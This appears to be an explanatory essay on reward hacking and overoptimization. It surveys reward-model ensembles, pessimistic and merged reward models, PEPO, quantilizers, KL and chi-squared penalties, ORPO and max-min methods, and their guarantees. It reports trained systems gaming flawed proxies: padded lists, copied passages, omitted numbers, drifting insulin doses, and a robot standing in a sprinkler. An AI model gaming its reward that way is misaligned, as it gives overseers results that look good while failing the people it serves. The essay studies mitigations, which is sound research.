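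Optimization doubled the length of summaries of Reddit posts and made them copy much longer passages from the original. The people who made the comparisons had favoured slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, and optimization greatly exaggerated both tendencies. Training for factual accuracy instead made summaries shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Every member of the ensemble produced this behaviour, so a cautious rule had no disagreement to act on.

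Adding a third response to the two-response example shows the problem. Suppose it is a padded list with a true value of 1.0, and the five reward models score it 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.2 and 2.8. Its mean score is 3.0, its lowest is 2.8, and its variance is as small as the plain answer's, so all three rules choose it.

More generally, the score that member i gives a response is

score = true value + shared error + individual error

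Disagreement among the members depends only on their individual errors. If these are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, taking the lowest of five scores lowers the score by about 0.58 on average, whether the shared error is zero or ten. Adding members improves the estimate of the spread, which five members measure poorly, but does not change the shared error.

Disagreement among members that differ only in their seeds measures how much a score varies between training runs. This is useful, but narrower than uncertainty about what people want. The members may share mistakes because they were trained on the same flawed judgements, have similar architectures, or were pretrained on similar text. The lists are puzzling because the preference data showed no obvious preference for them.

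Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between one answer and another, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization moves a language model away from that data, towards responses that all the ensemble's members may misjudge in the same way.

A cautious method based on disagreement needs an assumption that connects disagreement to error. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) explicitly assumes that the expected error in the reward is no larger than some increasing function of disagreement among the system's own value estimates and disagreement among the people who label its behaviour. This assumption can fail, as it does with the padded list, where the error is large but the reward models barely disagree.

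Including the labellers' disagreement helps when people hold different views, since the models in an ensemble trained on pooled labels may converge on a compromise that hides the dispute. It doesn't help when all the labellers make the same mistake. Singha reports up to 93.6 percent less reward hacking, but the experiments used grid worlds and simulated robot tasks with artificial labellers, which are very different from judging text.

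### Why the two studies reached different verdicts

Coste and colleagues concluded that conservative ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, and also in reinforcement learning when combined with a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. These conclusions differ in large part because the two studies got their labels from different sources.

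In the gold-model experiments, the gold model both produced the labels and judged the results. It had learned from human preferences, so it may well have shared some of human judges' weaknesses, but the experiments treated its scores as correct. If it overrated long answers, a language model that learned to write them would appear to have improved. The label noise was also unusually harmless, because flipping labels at random makes comparisons less informative without tying mistakes to any feature of the text. A human judge who tires of checking details and goes by length makes mistakes that all five reward models can learn.

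The experiments also optimized differently. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate language model roughly to convergence for each strength of the KL penalty. Coste and colleagues tracked the KL divergence and the score over a single training run. At any point in such a run, another language model with the same KL divergence from the initial model may exploit the reward model more thoroughly, and longer training could find it.

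Differences in the ensembles cannot explain the more pessimistic verdict. Eisenstein and colleagues tested separately pretrained reward models, which vary more than models that differ only in fine-tuning, and still found shared mistakes. They note that researchers who reported disappointing results with ensembles in 2022 blamed shared pretraining. That explanation appears partly right, since separate pretraining helped but did not eliminate the shared mistakes.

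The two groups disagree more in their conclusions than in their measurements. Both found that ensembles usually beat single reward models, and both found overoptimization in reinforcement learning when the KL penalty was absent or weak. The more cautious conclusion is the better guide for training on human judgements, because those judgements can contain systematic mistakes that the gold-model setup rules out by definition.

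### Merging an ensemble into one reward model

An ensemble of five reward models needs about five times as much computation to score a response as a single model does, and pretraining the members separately takes far more. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) tries to keep the benefit of several members while using only one reward model during optimization.

The method copies certain layers of a language model into eight "experts". One expert is always active, and a routing mechanism selects a few of the other seven for each piece of text. After the model is trained on preference data, the method takes a weighted average of the experts' parameters to produce a single reward model of the original size. The always-active expert has a fixed weight of 0.75, and the other weights are tuned on 1,000 comparisons.

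In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, the merged reward models generally led to higher gold scores than ensembles of four that used the mean, the lowest score or a variance penalty. The gold score still fell after its peak, but it ended well above the score with an ordinary reward model. The outcome also depended on the fixed weight. At 0.1, the proxy score rose late in training while the gold score fell, as in classic overoptimization.

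Some of the baselines were weak. On one set of helpfulness comparisons, the ordinary reward model of this size picked the preferred response only 44.6 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. The ensembles scored about 55 percent and the best merged model 57.6 percent. The gold model was also trained on the same preference data, so the test could not reveal mistakes that came from that data.

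Merging also removes the warning signal that disagreement between experts provides. Once their parameters are averaged, each response gets a single score, which doesn't show whether the experts' individual scores agreed. Averaging may smooth out an individual expert's mistakes, but it leaves no set of candidate reward models to be cautious over.

### Training a reward model to be pessimistic

An ensemble finds disagreement by luck, when different training runs happen to extrapolate differently. PET, the method that Xu and colleagues use to train the pessimistic reward model described earlier, searches for it. Its training objective is

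minimize [V(best-of-n policy) − V(reference policy)] + β × (prediction loss on the comparisons)

where V is the average score that the reward model gives to a policy's responses. The candidate set is, in effect, every reward function that the network can represent and that fits the data reasonably well. β controls how closely it has to fit. Each training step moves towards the candidate that is least favourable to the responses the current reward model likes best.

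This could catch some mistakes that an ordinary ensemble misses. Suppose the comparisons include summaries of up to 50 words and people slightly prefer the longer ones. Five ordinary reward models may all extend that preference to summaries of 200 words. But a reward function that favours length only up to 50 words fits the data just as well, and the adversarial search could find it because it gives the 200-word summaries a lower reward. However, if people chose badly among the short summaries, the requirement to fit their choices would preserve the error.

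The win rate against human-written summaries rose from 32.0 to 39.2 percent with 64 responses to choose from, as mentioned earlier, but only from 34.2 to 36.8 percent with 128. Reinforcement learning gave more striking results. All the models in the next table had about a billion parameters, and another language model judged the summaries.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without KL penalty |
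|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, optimizing the ordinary reward model ruined the summaries, while optimizing the pessimistic one worked well even though the language model moved far from its starting point. This is good evidence that pessimism removes a lot of exploitable error. But its best result beat ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty by only 0.6 points. In head-to-head comparisons with six alternatives, the pessimistic method won between 50.1 and 72.0 percent of the time. Combining pessimism with a KL penalty worked worse than using either alone.

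On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, the method scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The model that judged the tone had also produced the preference labels, so this comparison again doesn't test whether the labels match what people want.

Xu and colleagues prove that their method does nearly as well as any best-of-n policy that the data cover adequately, given enough comparisons. The proof assumes realizability, meaning here that the network can represent the true reward, and it applies only to best-of-n policies. Choosing the best of 64 responses moves the policy at most about 3.2 nats from the model that generates them, whereas the successful run without a penalty ended 114 nats from its reference policy. The theorem therefore does not explain that experimental result.

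### Ensembles without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model to make preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. It still has an implicit reward, which depends on how much training has raised or lowered the probability of a response. DPO also overoptimizes. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which the win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. The version with the lowest error on held-out comparisons was not the best one.

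The PEPO method divides the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a lightweight variant of the language model on each. When answering a prompt, the system favours responses to which every variant gives a reasonably high probability. Apart from a correction that depends on the prompt, it scores each response by the lowest probability that any variant gives it, then rescales the scores so that they add up to one.

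Suppose there are two variants and three possible responses. One variant gives the responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The lower probabilities for each response are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 after rescaling. The system therefore usually gives the second response, which is not the most probable under either variant but has a moderate probability under both.

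The system can sample from the combined distribution without listing every possible response, which would be impossible for a real language model. It draws a response from one variant and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any variant gives that response, divided by the probability the chosen variant gives it. In the example, it accepts half of its draws on average. The more the variants disagree, the more draws it needs. For most of their experiments, Barla and colleagues used a faster approximation that combines the variants one word fragment at a time.

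The experiments covered models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method won 76.1 percent of comparisons with the starting model, against 70.7 percent for a rival that uses a chi-squared penalty. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, it won 87.2 percent, against 82.8 percent for the rival. The win rates levelled off rather than dropping as they had under ordinary DPO, and this took only three variants for the Llama model and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. In the smaller models, adding more variants made the results worse because each variant had less data to learn from.

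The accompanying theorem concerns how much data the method needs. Suppose the best response to a prompt makes up 10 percent of the responses in the dataset and the rarest makes up 0.1 percent. A measure of coverage based only on the best policy is then 1/0.1 = 10, and one based on every policy is 1/0.001 = 1,000. The guarantee for PEPO depends on the smaller number, whereas guarantees for ordinary DPO depend on the larger one, because an optimizer that ignores uncertainty may favor a rare response whose quality was estimated wrongly.

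The proof covers only a *tabular* setting, in which the system learns about each prompt and response separately. Its bound grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of responses, so it gives no useful figure for ordinary text. For one prompt with ten possible responses, the theorem's formula requires 27 variants for 95 percent confidence. The good results with two or three variants suggest that the theory requires more than is necessary in practice, or that the experiments benefit from something the theory leaves out.

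Training the variants on separate subsets makes their disagreement more informative than changing only the seed, because the disagreement also reflects which comparisons each variant saw. A mistake by one unusual judge may affect only one subset, in which case the other variants can offset it. But if most judges prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, every subset will contain that preference, and all the variants will score the wrong answer higher.

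## Staying close to behaviour already known to be acceptable

An ensemble cannot detect an error that all its members make in the same way, and such errors are most likely on responses far from their training data. Developers can avoid such responses by keeping the system close to a *reference policy*, a known way of behaving, such as how the model behaved before optimization or how ordinary drivers drive. This requires no list of candidate objectives, but it protects against only some errors in the proxy, and which ones depends on how the method measures distance from the reference.

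Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, treat staying close to known behaviour as a crude form of pessimism. They study systems that must choose a policy from a fixed record of past experience. Such a system picks the policy with the highest estimated value, so one large overestimate can mislead it, whereas underestimates matter only if they affect every good policy. To guard against overestimates, the system can lower each policy's estimated value according to how little the data show about it, or how far it departs from the policy that produced the data. They show that the second penalty is a special case of the first, with a trivial measure of uncertainty that ignores how much the data show.

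### Sampling from the best actions

Jessica Taylor developed an early rule of this kind, the *quantilizer*, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a reference distribution over actions, such as those a human trader might take. It ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the top-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and samples from these in proportion to their original probabilities.

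No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Let π₀(a) be an action's probability under the reference, π(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) the harm it does, which is never negative. Then

Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ Σ [π₀(a)/q] c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm under the reference

If the trader would cause a crash once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most once in 10,000.

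Nobody has to say what the harm is, because the bound holds for every possible c. The quantilizer therefore guards against a whole class of true objectives, namely all those that equal the proxy minus some harm that is small on average under the reference. No other policy that satisfies the bound for every such harm gets a higher proxy score. Making any action more than 1/q times as likely would break the bound for a harm that only that action causes, and the quantilizer already moves as much probability as this limit allows to the highest-scoring actions. (The adversary in conditional value at risk faces the same kind of limit when it raises the probability of bad outcomes.)

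A smaller q raises the proxy score and weakens the protection. Suppose proxy scores under the reference are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the average harm is 0.01 in the same units.

| q | Average proxy score | Most harm possible | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
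| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The guarantee rises and then collapses, much like the true objective under overoptimization. The best q depends on the average harm, which the designer must estimate. *When to use quantilization* adds that, under one set of assumptions, quantilizing is best if some fairly common actions do much better than imitation, and plain imitation is best otherwise.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar bound. If the response it returns is harmful, at least one of the n responses it drew was harmful, so the chance of harm is at most n times the reference model's. Picking the best of 64 responses can make any particular kind of bad response at most 64 times as common, however flawed the reward model is.

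### When small departures add up

The quantilizer's bound applies to a single choice. A system that quantilizes separately at each of T steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to (1/q)^T times as likely. If q is 0.01, that factor reaches a million after three steps, so the bound no longer limits the probability of a sequence that originally had a one-in-a-million chance.

Quantilizing over complete plans restores the bound but allows little improvement over the reference policy. Suppose a task requires ten independent decisions, and the reference policy gets each one right half the time. About one plan in 1,000 gets all ten right. Most plans in the top 1 percent get only nine right, so a quantilizer that samples from them gets all ten right about one time in ten. If the system spreads the same overall limit evenly over the ten decisions, it can discard only the worst 37 percent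 of options at each one. With 100 decisions, it can discard only the worst 4.5 percent.

Other methods that compare policies one action at a time face the same problem. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulator of insulin dosing for patients with diabetes. One policy tends to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy because the proxy penalizes the cost of insulin. Each dose looks ordinary, but the patient's glucose level drifts far outside the healthy range.

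Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare policies by their *occupancy measures*, which record the share of time a policy spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The patient's glucose level is part of the state, so the drift shows up immediately. They also prove that almost none of the penalties based only on action probabilities can guarantee a gain in true reward.

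For a chatbot that gives a single response to each prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent, because no later state depends on the response. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ as developers train language-model agents on long conversations and tool use.

### A proxy that works under ordinary behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in the situations they have in mind. In the earlier example of blocked on-ramps, average speed seemed a sensible reward because higher speeds go with shorter journeys in ordinary traffic. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the problem did not appear in their behaviour.

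Laidlaw and colleagues use this idea to define reward hacking. A proxy is *r-correlated* with the true reward if the two have a correlation of r, greater than zero, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy gives less true reward than the reference policy. Earlier definitions required a good proxy to be a rescaled copy of the true reward, or to stay within a fixed distance of it everywhere. This one lets the proxy and the true reward differ by any amount on states and actions that the reference policy never visits.

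The correlation alone yields a guarantee. Both rewards are measured in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and G is the new policy's gain in proxy reward. For each state and action, d is the ratio of the new occupancy measure to the reference one, minus 1. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², is the average of d² under the reference occupancy measure.

The gain under any reward is the average of d times that reward under the reference. We can therefore treat d and the rewards as vectors, where gains are dot products and the correlation r is the cosine of the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The vector d has length √χ², and its component along the proxy has length G, so its perpendicular component has length √(χ² − G²).

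The true reward is r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times something uncorrelated with the proxy. At worst, that unknown part points directly against the remainder, so

true gain ≥ r G − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − G²)

With r at 0.8 and a proxy gain G of 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.2 when χ² is 2, but a loss of up to 0.4 is possible when χ² is 5. The guarantee is positive only if G² is larger than (1 − r²)χ². With G still at 1, χ² must therefore stay below 2.78 if r is 0.8 and below 1.19 if r is 0.4.

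This form of the bound comes from *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026). The earlier bound from Laidlaw and colleagues is slightly weaker, giving 0.19 and −0.43 in the same two cases, but both bounds are positive under exactly the same condition.

Liu and colleagues derive their bound by applying maximin to the set of all rewards that have correlation r with the proxy. Every candidate in this set has the same mean and variance under the reference policy, which fixes the zero point and scale that maximin otherwise leaves unspecified. Like other rescaling by variance, this discards information about which candidate has higher stakes. An optimizer that maximizes the bound guards against all these candidates without listing them.

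### Why chi-squared is stricter than KL

The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio of how many times more likely a policy makes each action than the reference policy does, while the KL divergence uses the logarithm of that ratio. The two differ most when optimization makes a rare action much more likely, for example by raising its probability to 10 percent.

| Probability under the reference | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
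|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.60 | 99.8 |
| 1 in a million | 1.06 | 10,000 |

If the action starts out 10,000 times rarer, the KL penalty becomes about seven times larger and the chi-squared divergence about 12,000 times larger. The evidence for the proxy is weakest for rare actions, which favours the chi-squared penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a language model under a KL penalty may still produce nonsensical text, because the penalty grows so slowly as outputs become rarer.

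Laidlaw and colleagues' method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), maximizes the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². The theory recommends a smaller multiple when the correlation is stronger. They can't compute the occupancy ratio directly in a large environment, so they train a second network, the *discriminator*, to tell which of the two policies produced a given state and action. They then estimate the ratio from its output.

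### Results in five environments

In the traffic environment, the proxy is average speed and the true reward depends on commuting time. In the pandemic environment, the task is to set the level of lockdown restrictions, and the proxy omits their political downsides. In the glucose environment, the proxy concerns the cost of treatment. In the chatbot environment, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true objective. The last environment is a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy gives it extra reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered.

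The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
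| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | none |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the optimized policy did much worse than the reference in every environment. Penalizing changes in occupancy made the most difference in the glucose environment, as the insulin example suggests. In the pandemic environment, a KL penalty on the states visited did better than chi-squared, scoring −10.24. Laidlaw and colleagues give no result for training the chatbot on the larger reward model because they found that enough optimization could hack that model too.

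These scores are somewhat inflated because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty weights and reported the one that gave the most true reward. A designer who can't observe the true reward couldn't choose the weight this way.

Liu and colleagues instead chose the assumed correlation r using the worst-case score. The next table compares their max-min method with ORPO. The worst-case scores are in standard deviations, with the reference policy at zero, and exclude states and actions that the reference never visits. The reference scores differ somewhat from those above, so the table compares the methods within each row.

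| Environment | True reward: reference | True reward: ORPO | True reward: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

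The max-min method beat the reference policy and had a better worst case than ORPO in all five environments. But ORPO earned more true reward in three of them, since a method designed to do well under every correlated objective will usually give up some reward on the one that turns out to be right. On the chatbot task, an ensemble of reward models reached only 16.12.

Part of max-min's worst-case advantage over ORPO came from training the discriminator more thoroughly. When Liu and colleagues gave ORPO the same discriminator training, its worst case on the tomato task improved to −1.09, better than max-min's score. Max-min visited unfamiliar states and actions about a third as often as ORPO, but this would reverse the ranking only if those states and actions were worse than roughly −13,000 standard deviations.

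The worst-case scores are all negative, even though an exact solution to the max-min problem could never score below zero. Copying the reference policy already scores exactly zero. Training must have either fallen short of that solution or relied on inaccurate divergence estimates. With negative scores, the theorem did not guarantee that any of the five policies was an improvement, although all five did better than the reference policy on the hidden true reward.

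The method is also sensitive to r. In the traffic environment, seven of the nine values that Liu and colleagues tried produced a policy worse than the reference. They suggest starting with a moderate value, or estimating r from a sample of states and actions for which somebody can supply the true reward.

A narrower set of candidate rewards can give a positive worst-case score. Another version of the method considers only weighted sums of known features, with no negative weights, and its worst-case score was +0.20 in the traffic environment and +0.65 in the pandemic environment. These scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when Liu and colleagues recalculated them using the features of the true reward, some of which were missing during training.

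### Stopping before the directions conflict

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) stop the optimization early instead of penalizing distance. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in the same space, and a policy's total reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

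Training moves the point in the proxy's direction until the point reaches a face of the solid. The point then has to slide along that face, and later along other faces and edges, at an increasing angle to the proxy's direction. A move increases the true reward only if it is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction.

Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. In the worst case, the true reward lies on the far side of the proxy from the move, so the angle between the move and the true reward is the move's angle to the proxy plus θ. A move is therefore safe if its angle to the proxy is below 90° − θ, and the method stops when a move reaches that limit. If θ is 30°, for example, training continues while each move is less than 60° from the proxy.

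A correlation is also the cosine of an angle, and 0.8 corresponds to about 37 degrees. But the correlation gives more weight to states and actions that the reference policy visits often, whereas the angle used by Karwowski and colleagues doesn't depend on a reference policy. Their guarantee can therefore extend to situations that nobody has tested, provided the designer has some reason other than good results under ordinary behaviour to believe that the bound on the angle holds there.

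To find out how often such a rule is needed, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial environments, drew pairs of random rewards, and blended them to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. As the proxy was optimized, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. This is evidence against the idea that every imperfect proxy eventually backfires, although a random blend may fail more or less often than a reward that a person designed.

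### The errors that a KL penalty covers

Penalizing a policy for moving away from the reference can be equivalent to being cautious about the reward. Liu and colleagues describe several earlier proofs of this for other penalties. In one, Esther Derman and colleagues (2021) showed that an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for acting more randomly, is equivalent to preparing for a worst-case change in the reward.

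A similar identity holds for the KL penalty when the system makes a single choice, such as a response to a prompt:

E_π[R] − β KL(π‖π₀) = min over Δ of E_π[R − Δ]

The minimum is taken over every Δ for which the average of exp(Δ/β) under the reference is at most 1. An adversary may subtract Δ(a) from the reward of each response a, within a limit that depends on how common the response was under the reference. For the policy that raised a one-in-a-million action to 10 percent, with β at 1, the adversary subtracts 11.5 from that action's reward and adds about 0.1 to the reward of every other action. This lowers the policy's average reward by 1.06, which equals the KL divergence in the earlier table.

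The adversary can subtract at most β log(1/p) from the proxy score of an action with reference probability p, which is about 13.8β when p is one in a million. This limit grows slowly as the action gets rarer. If the proxy overestimates rare actions by much more than this limit, the adversary can't represent the error, and the penalty doesn't protect against it.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if its chance of exceeding a high value falls more slowly than any exponential as that value rises. They prove that if X is heavy-tailed and V is not, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, but essentially no more true reward than the reference policy.

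These policies almost always behave like the reference but very occasionally produce a response with an enormous error. Suppose the chance that X exceeds t is 1/t³ under the reference. A policy that makes X exceed one million in 1 of every 10,000 responses raises the average proxy reward by at least 100. Its KL divergence is only about 0.003 nats, compared with up to 3.2 for picking the best of 64 responses. The true reward hardly changes, because 9,999 responses in 10,000 still come from the reference. If the chance of exceeding t were instead exp(−t), the same change would require a KL divergence of about 100 nats.

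The chi-squared penalty for the policy with the 1/t³ tail is about ten billion. More generally, each way of limiting departure from the reference policy requires a different assumption about the errors under that policy.

| Limit on | Average error under the new policy is at most | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability ratio, 1/q | (1/q) × average size of the error | A finite average |
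| Chi-squared divergence | Reference average + σ√χ² | A finite standard deviation, σ |
| KL divergence | σ√(2 KL), for normal errors with mean zero | Tails that fall at least exponentially |

A quantilizer keeps expected harm within its limit even when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, but it may not improve the true reward, V. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent of V and their tail is sufficiently heavier than V's, conditioning on ever higher proxy scores brings the average of V back to its starting value. Making q very small would then gain nothing, because the selected actions would be those with the largest errors.

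The theorem on KL shows that these bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary training with a fixed penalty weight would increase both the proxy reward and the KL divergence, and the true reward might then grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed level, as some developers do, because the optimizer can then raise the proxy reward by making the policy's occasional hacks more extreme while its other responses get worse.

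They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. However, they acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice. It can fail when errors depend on features of the text, as they did in the reward models that came to favour lists and copied passages.

Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 pieces of text from a chat model looked approximately normal. Scores for random strings were harder to interpret for the larger reward model, but still consistent with light tails. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Producing the best of these 1 percent of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats but raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so it was a poor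 way to exploit the reward model.

This is reassuring about those two models, though light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. A reward with a fixed maximum, such as the share of tests that a program passes, also rules out this failure. But a system can still hack such a reward, and optimization can still produce the ordinary decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

### Behaviour that the reference never shows

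If the reference policy never takes some action in some state, then for any new policy that does, the probability ratio there is infinite, and so are the KL and chi-squared divergences. A quantilizer can't select the action at all. Liu and colleagues explain this in terms of candidate objectives. Correlation under the reference policy doesn't constrain the reward there, so the worst case can be arbitrarily bad, and only policies that avoid the action have a guarantee.

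The robot that had seen only dirt and grass would therefore avoid lava under any of these rules, but it would avoid a paved shortcut for the same reason. In inverse reward design, Alice could distinguish the two by giving the robot a prior under which paving is probably harmless. A limit on departure from the reference can't incorporate that knowledge, so it protects the robot by ruling out all new terrain. Laidlaw and colleagues note that their bound can't rise above zero if the only way to improve on the reference is to do something the reference never does. They also construct cases where the same is true even though a better policy uses only familiar states and actions.

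In practice the prohibition is less strict than in theory, because it relies on the discriminator to detect unfamiliar behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that, in the traffic environment, the original ORPO policy still visited states that the reference policy did not. In the pandemic and glucose environments, the discriminator flagged nothing as new for any policy, which may mean only that it can't detect rare events.

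Language models assign almost any text some tiny probability, so novelty is a matter of degree for them. The high-scoring input that Kwa and colleagues found had a log-probability of about −1,340. Using it 1 percent of the time produces a moderate KL divergence of 13 nats, but a chi-squared divergence with more than 500 digits. A chi-squared penalty would in effect rule out that input, along with any equally improbable text, even if it were excellent.

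All these guarantees also assume that the reference behaves acceptably. The quantilizer's bound multiplies the reference's expected harm by 1/q, so if human traders caused a crash one time in 100, the bound with q at 0.01 would allow a crash every time. Similarly, the definition of reward hacking doesn't cover a policy that slightly improves on a dangerous reference.

Recorded behaviour can be a poor reference even when it includes good examples. Buckman and colleagues consider a dataset with a few expert demonstrations and many random actions. A method that imitates the data gets worse as the random actions accumulate, while one that measures uncertainty directly can still follow the experts. Penalizing departures from the recorded behaviour is closer to imitation, and in their version the two become identical once the penalty's weight reaches 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor applied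 at each later step. If γ is 0.99, a weight of 0.01 is enough.

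## When the true goal is not among the candidates

Limiting departures from known behaviour guards against harms nobody has listed, but also rules out most new behaviour. Using a set of candidate goals allows more freedom, but relies on the set containing the true objective or something close to it. Researchers call this assumption *realizability*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that inverse reward design needs it, and say nobody should expect the method to work well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

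Without realizability, Bayesian learning can go wrong however much evidence arrives. Suppose a household robot starts out thinking its owner is equally likely to want coffee on 60 percent of mornings or on 40 percent, with tea on the rest. She actually wants coffee whenever she has slept badly, which happens at random on half of all mornings, but the robot has no concept of sleep. After 100 mornings, a count of 55 coffees and 45 teas would be quite ordinary, and it would make the robot about 98 percent sure of the 60 percent hypothesis. A few hundred mornings later, it may be just as sure of the 40 percent hypothesis. Demski describes this failure to settle in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, where he also doubts that people have a single true utility function for any hypothesis to match.

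### The objection from unrepresented features

The main objection to candidate sets is that they don't protect features that none of the candidates represents. A rule of caution changes the system's choice only where the candidates disagree, and they can disagree only about features they represent. An optimizer can therefore still push an unrepresented feature to an extreme, as Russell warned for a single objective. The candidate set is itself a specification that somebody wrote, so it can be a near-miss like any other.

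Armstrong otherwise defends averaging over candidates, but he accepts this in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. He writes that if an AI's goals refer only to world GDP and human survival, no function of those two variables will make it care whether people are happy.

Maximin, the variance penalty and the other rules that work on a list of candidates are cautious only where the candidates disagree. This is why ensembles failed on errors that every member shared. A quantilizer's caution doesn't depend on disagreement, and its bound covers harms that nobody could describe.

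The claim about representation is also right, but the candidates can represent a new thing without naming it. They need to be able to vary along the direction in which it differs from the old things. In the Lavaland experiments with raw observations, the robot avoided lava although its designer had no feature for it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that they might not. If Lavaland had described each terrain by the red, green and blue values of its colour, they think that probably no linear reward would have come close to the true one. It is easy to construct a case where this is fatal. Let dirt be (0.5, 0.3, 0.1), grass (0.2, 0.6, 0.1) and lava (0.8, 0, 0.1). Each of lava's numbers is twice the number for dirt minus the number for grass, so every linear reward obeys

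lava = 2 × dirt − grass = dirt + (dirt − grass)

Every candidate that ranks dirt above grass therefore ranks lava above dirt. The better the robot learns that Alice dislikes grass, the more strongly it favors lava. The worst-case rule can't help because these candidates all rank lava highest.

The last step of the objection needs the most care because, as with a single objective, optimization tends to sacrifice an omitted feature only if that feature competes with something the candidates value. Protecting a feature that the candidates represent may also happen to protect the omitted one.

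A robot can also notice that something is new without knowing whether it matters. No blend of the colours of dirt and grass produces that red, so a simple check of whether an observation falls within the range of the training data would flag it, even if driving on scores best under every candidate goal. The check would also flag a paved path, and it can miss harm when the observations look familiar, as when a cleaning product gives off fumes that the robot has no sensor to detect.

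### A necessary good in the wrong category

The true objective can be missing from the candidate set even when every variable is included. Armstrong sorts variables into those that are valuable roughly in proportion to their amount, those that are necessary for anything else to have value, and those that become disastrous below zero, such as the balance of happiness over suffering. He argues that putting a variable in the wrong category causes the same kind of failure as leaving it out.

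Suppose again that there are four goods and a budget of 4, and that every candidate values each good in proportion to its amount. All the candidates give the first three goods a weight of 1, but they give the fourth different weights, from 0.5 to 0.9. The best plan under every candidate is to have 4 units of the first three goods and none of the fourth, so averaging, maximin and minimax regret all choose it. If the fourth good is actually essential, as oxygen is, that plan is worthless. The candidates disagreed about the right good, but none gave it enough weight to change the plan.

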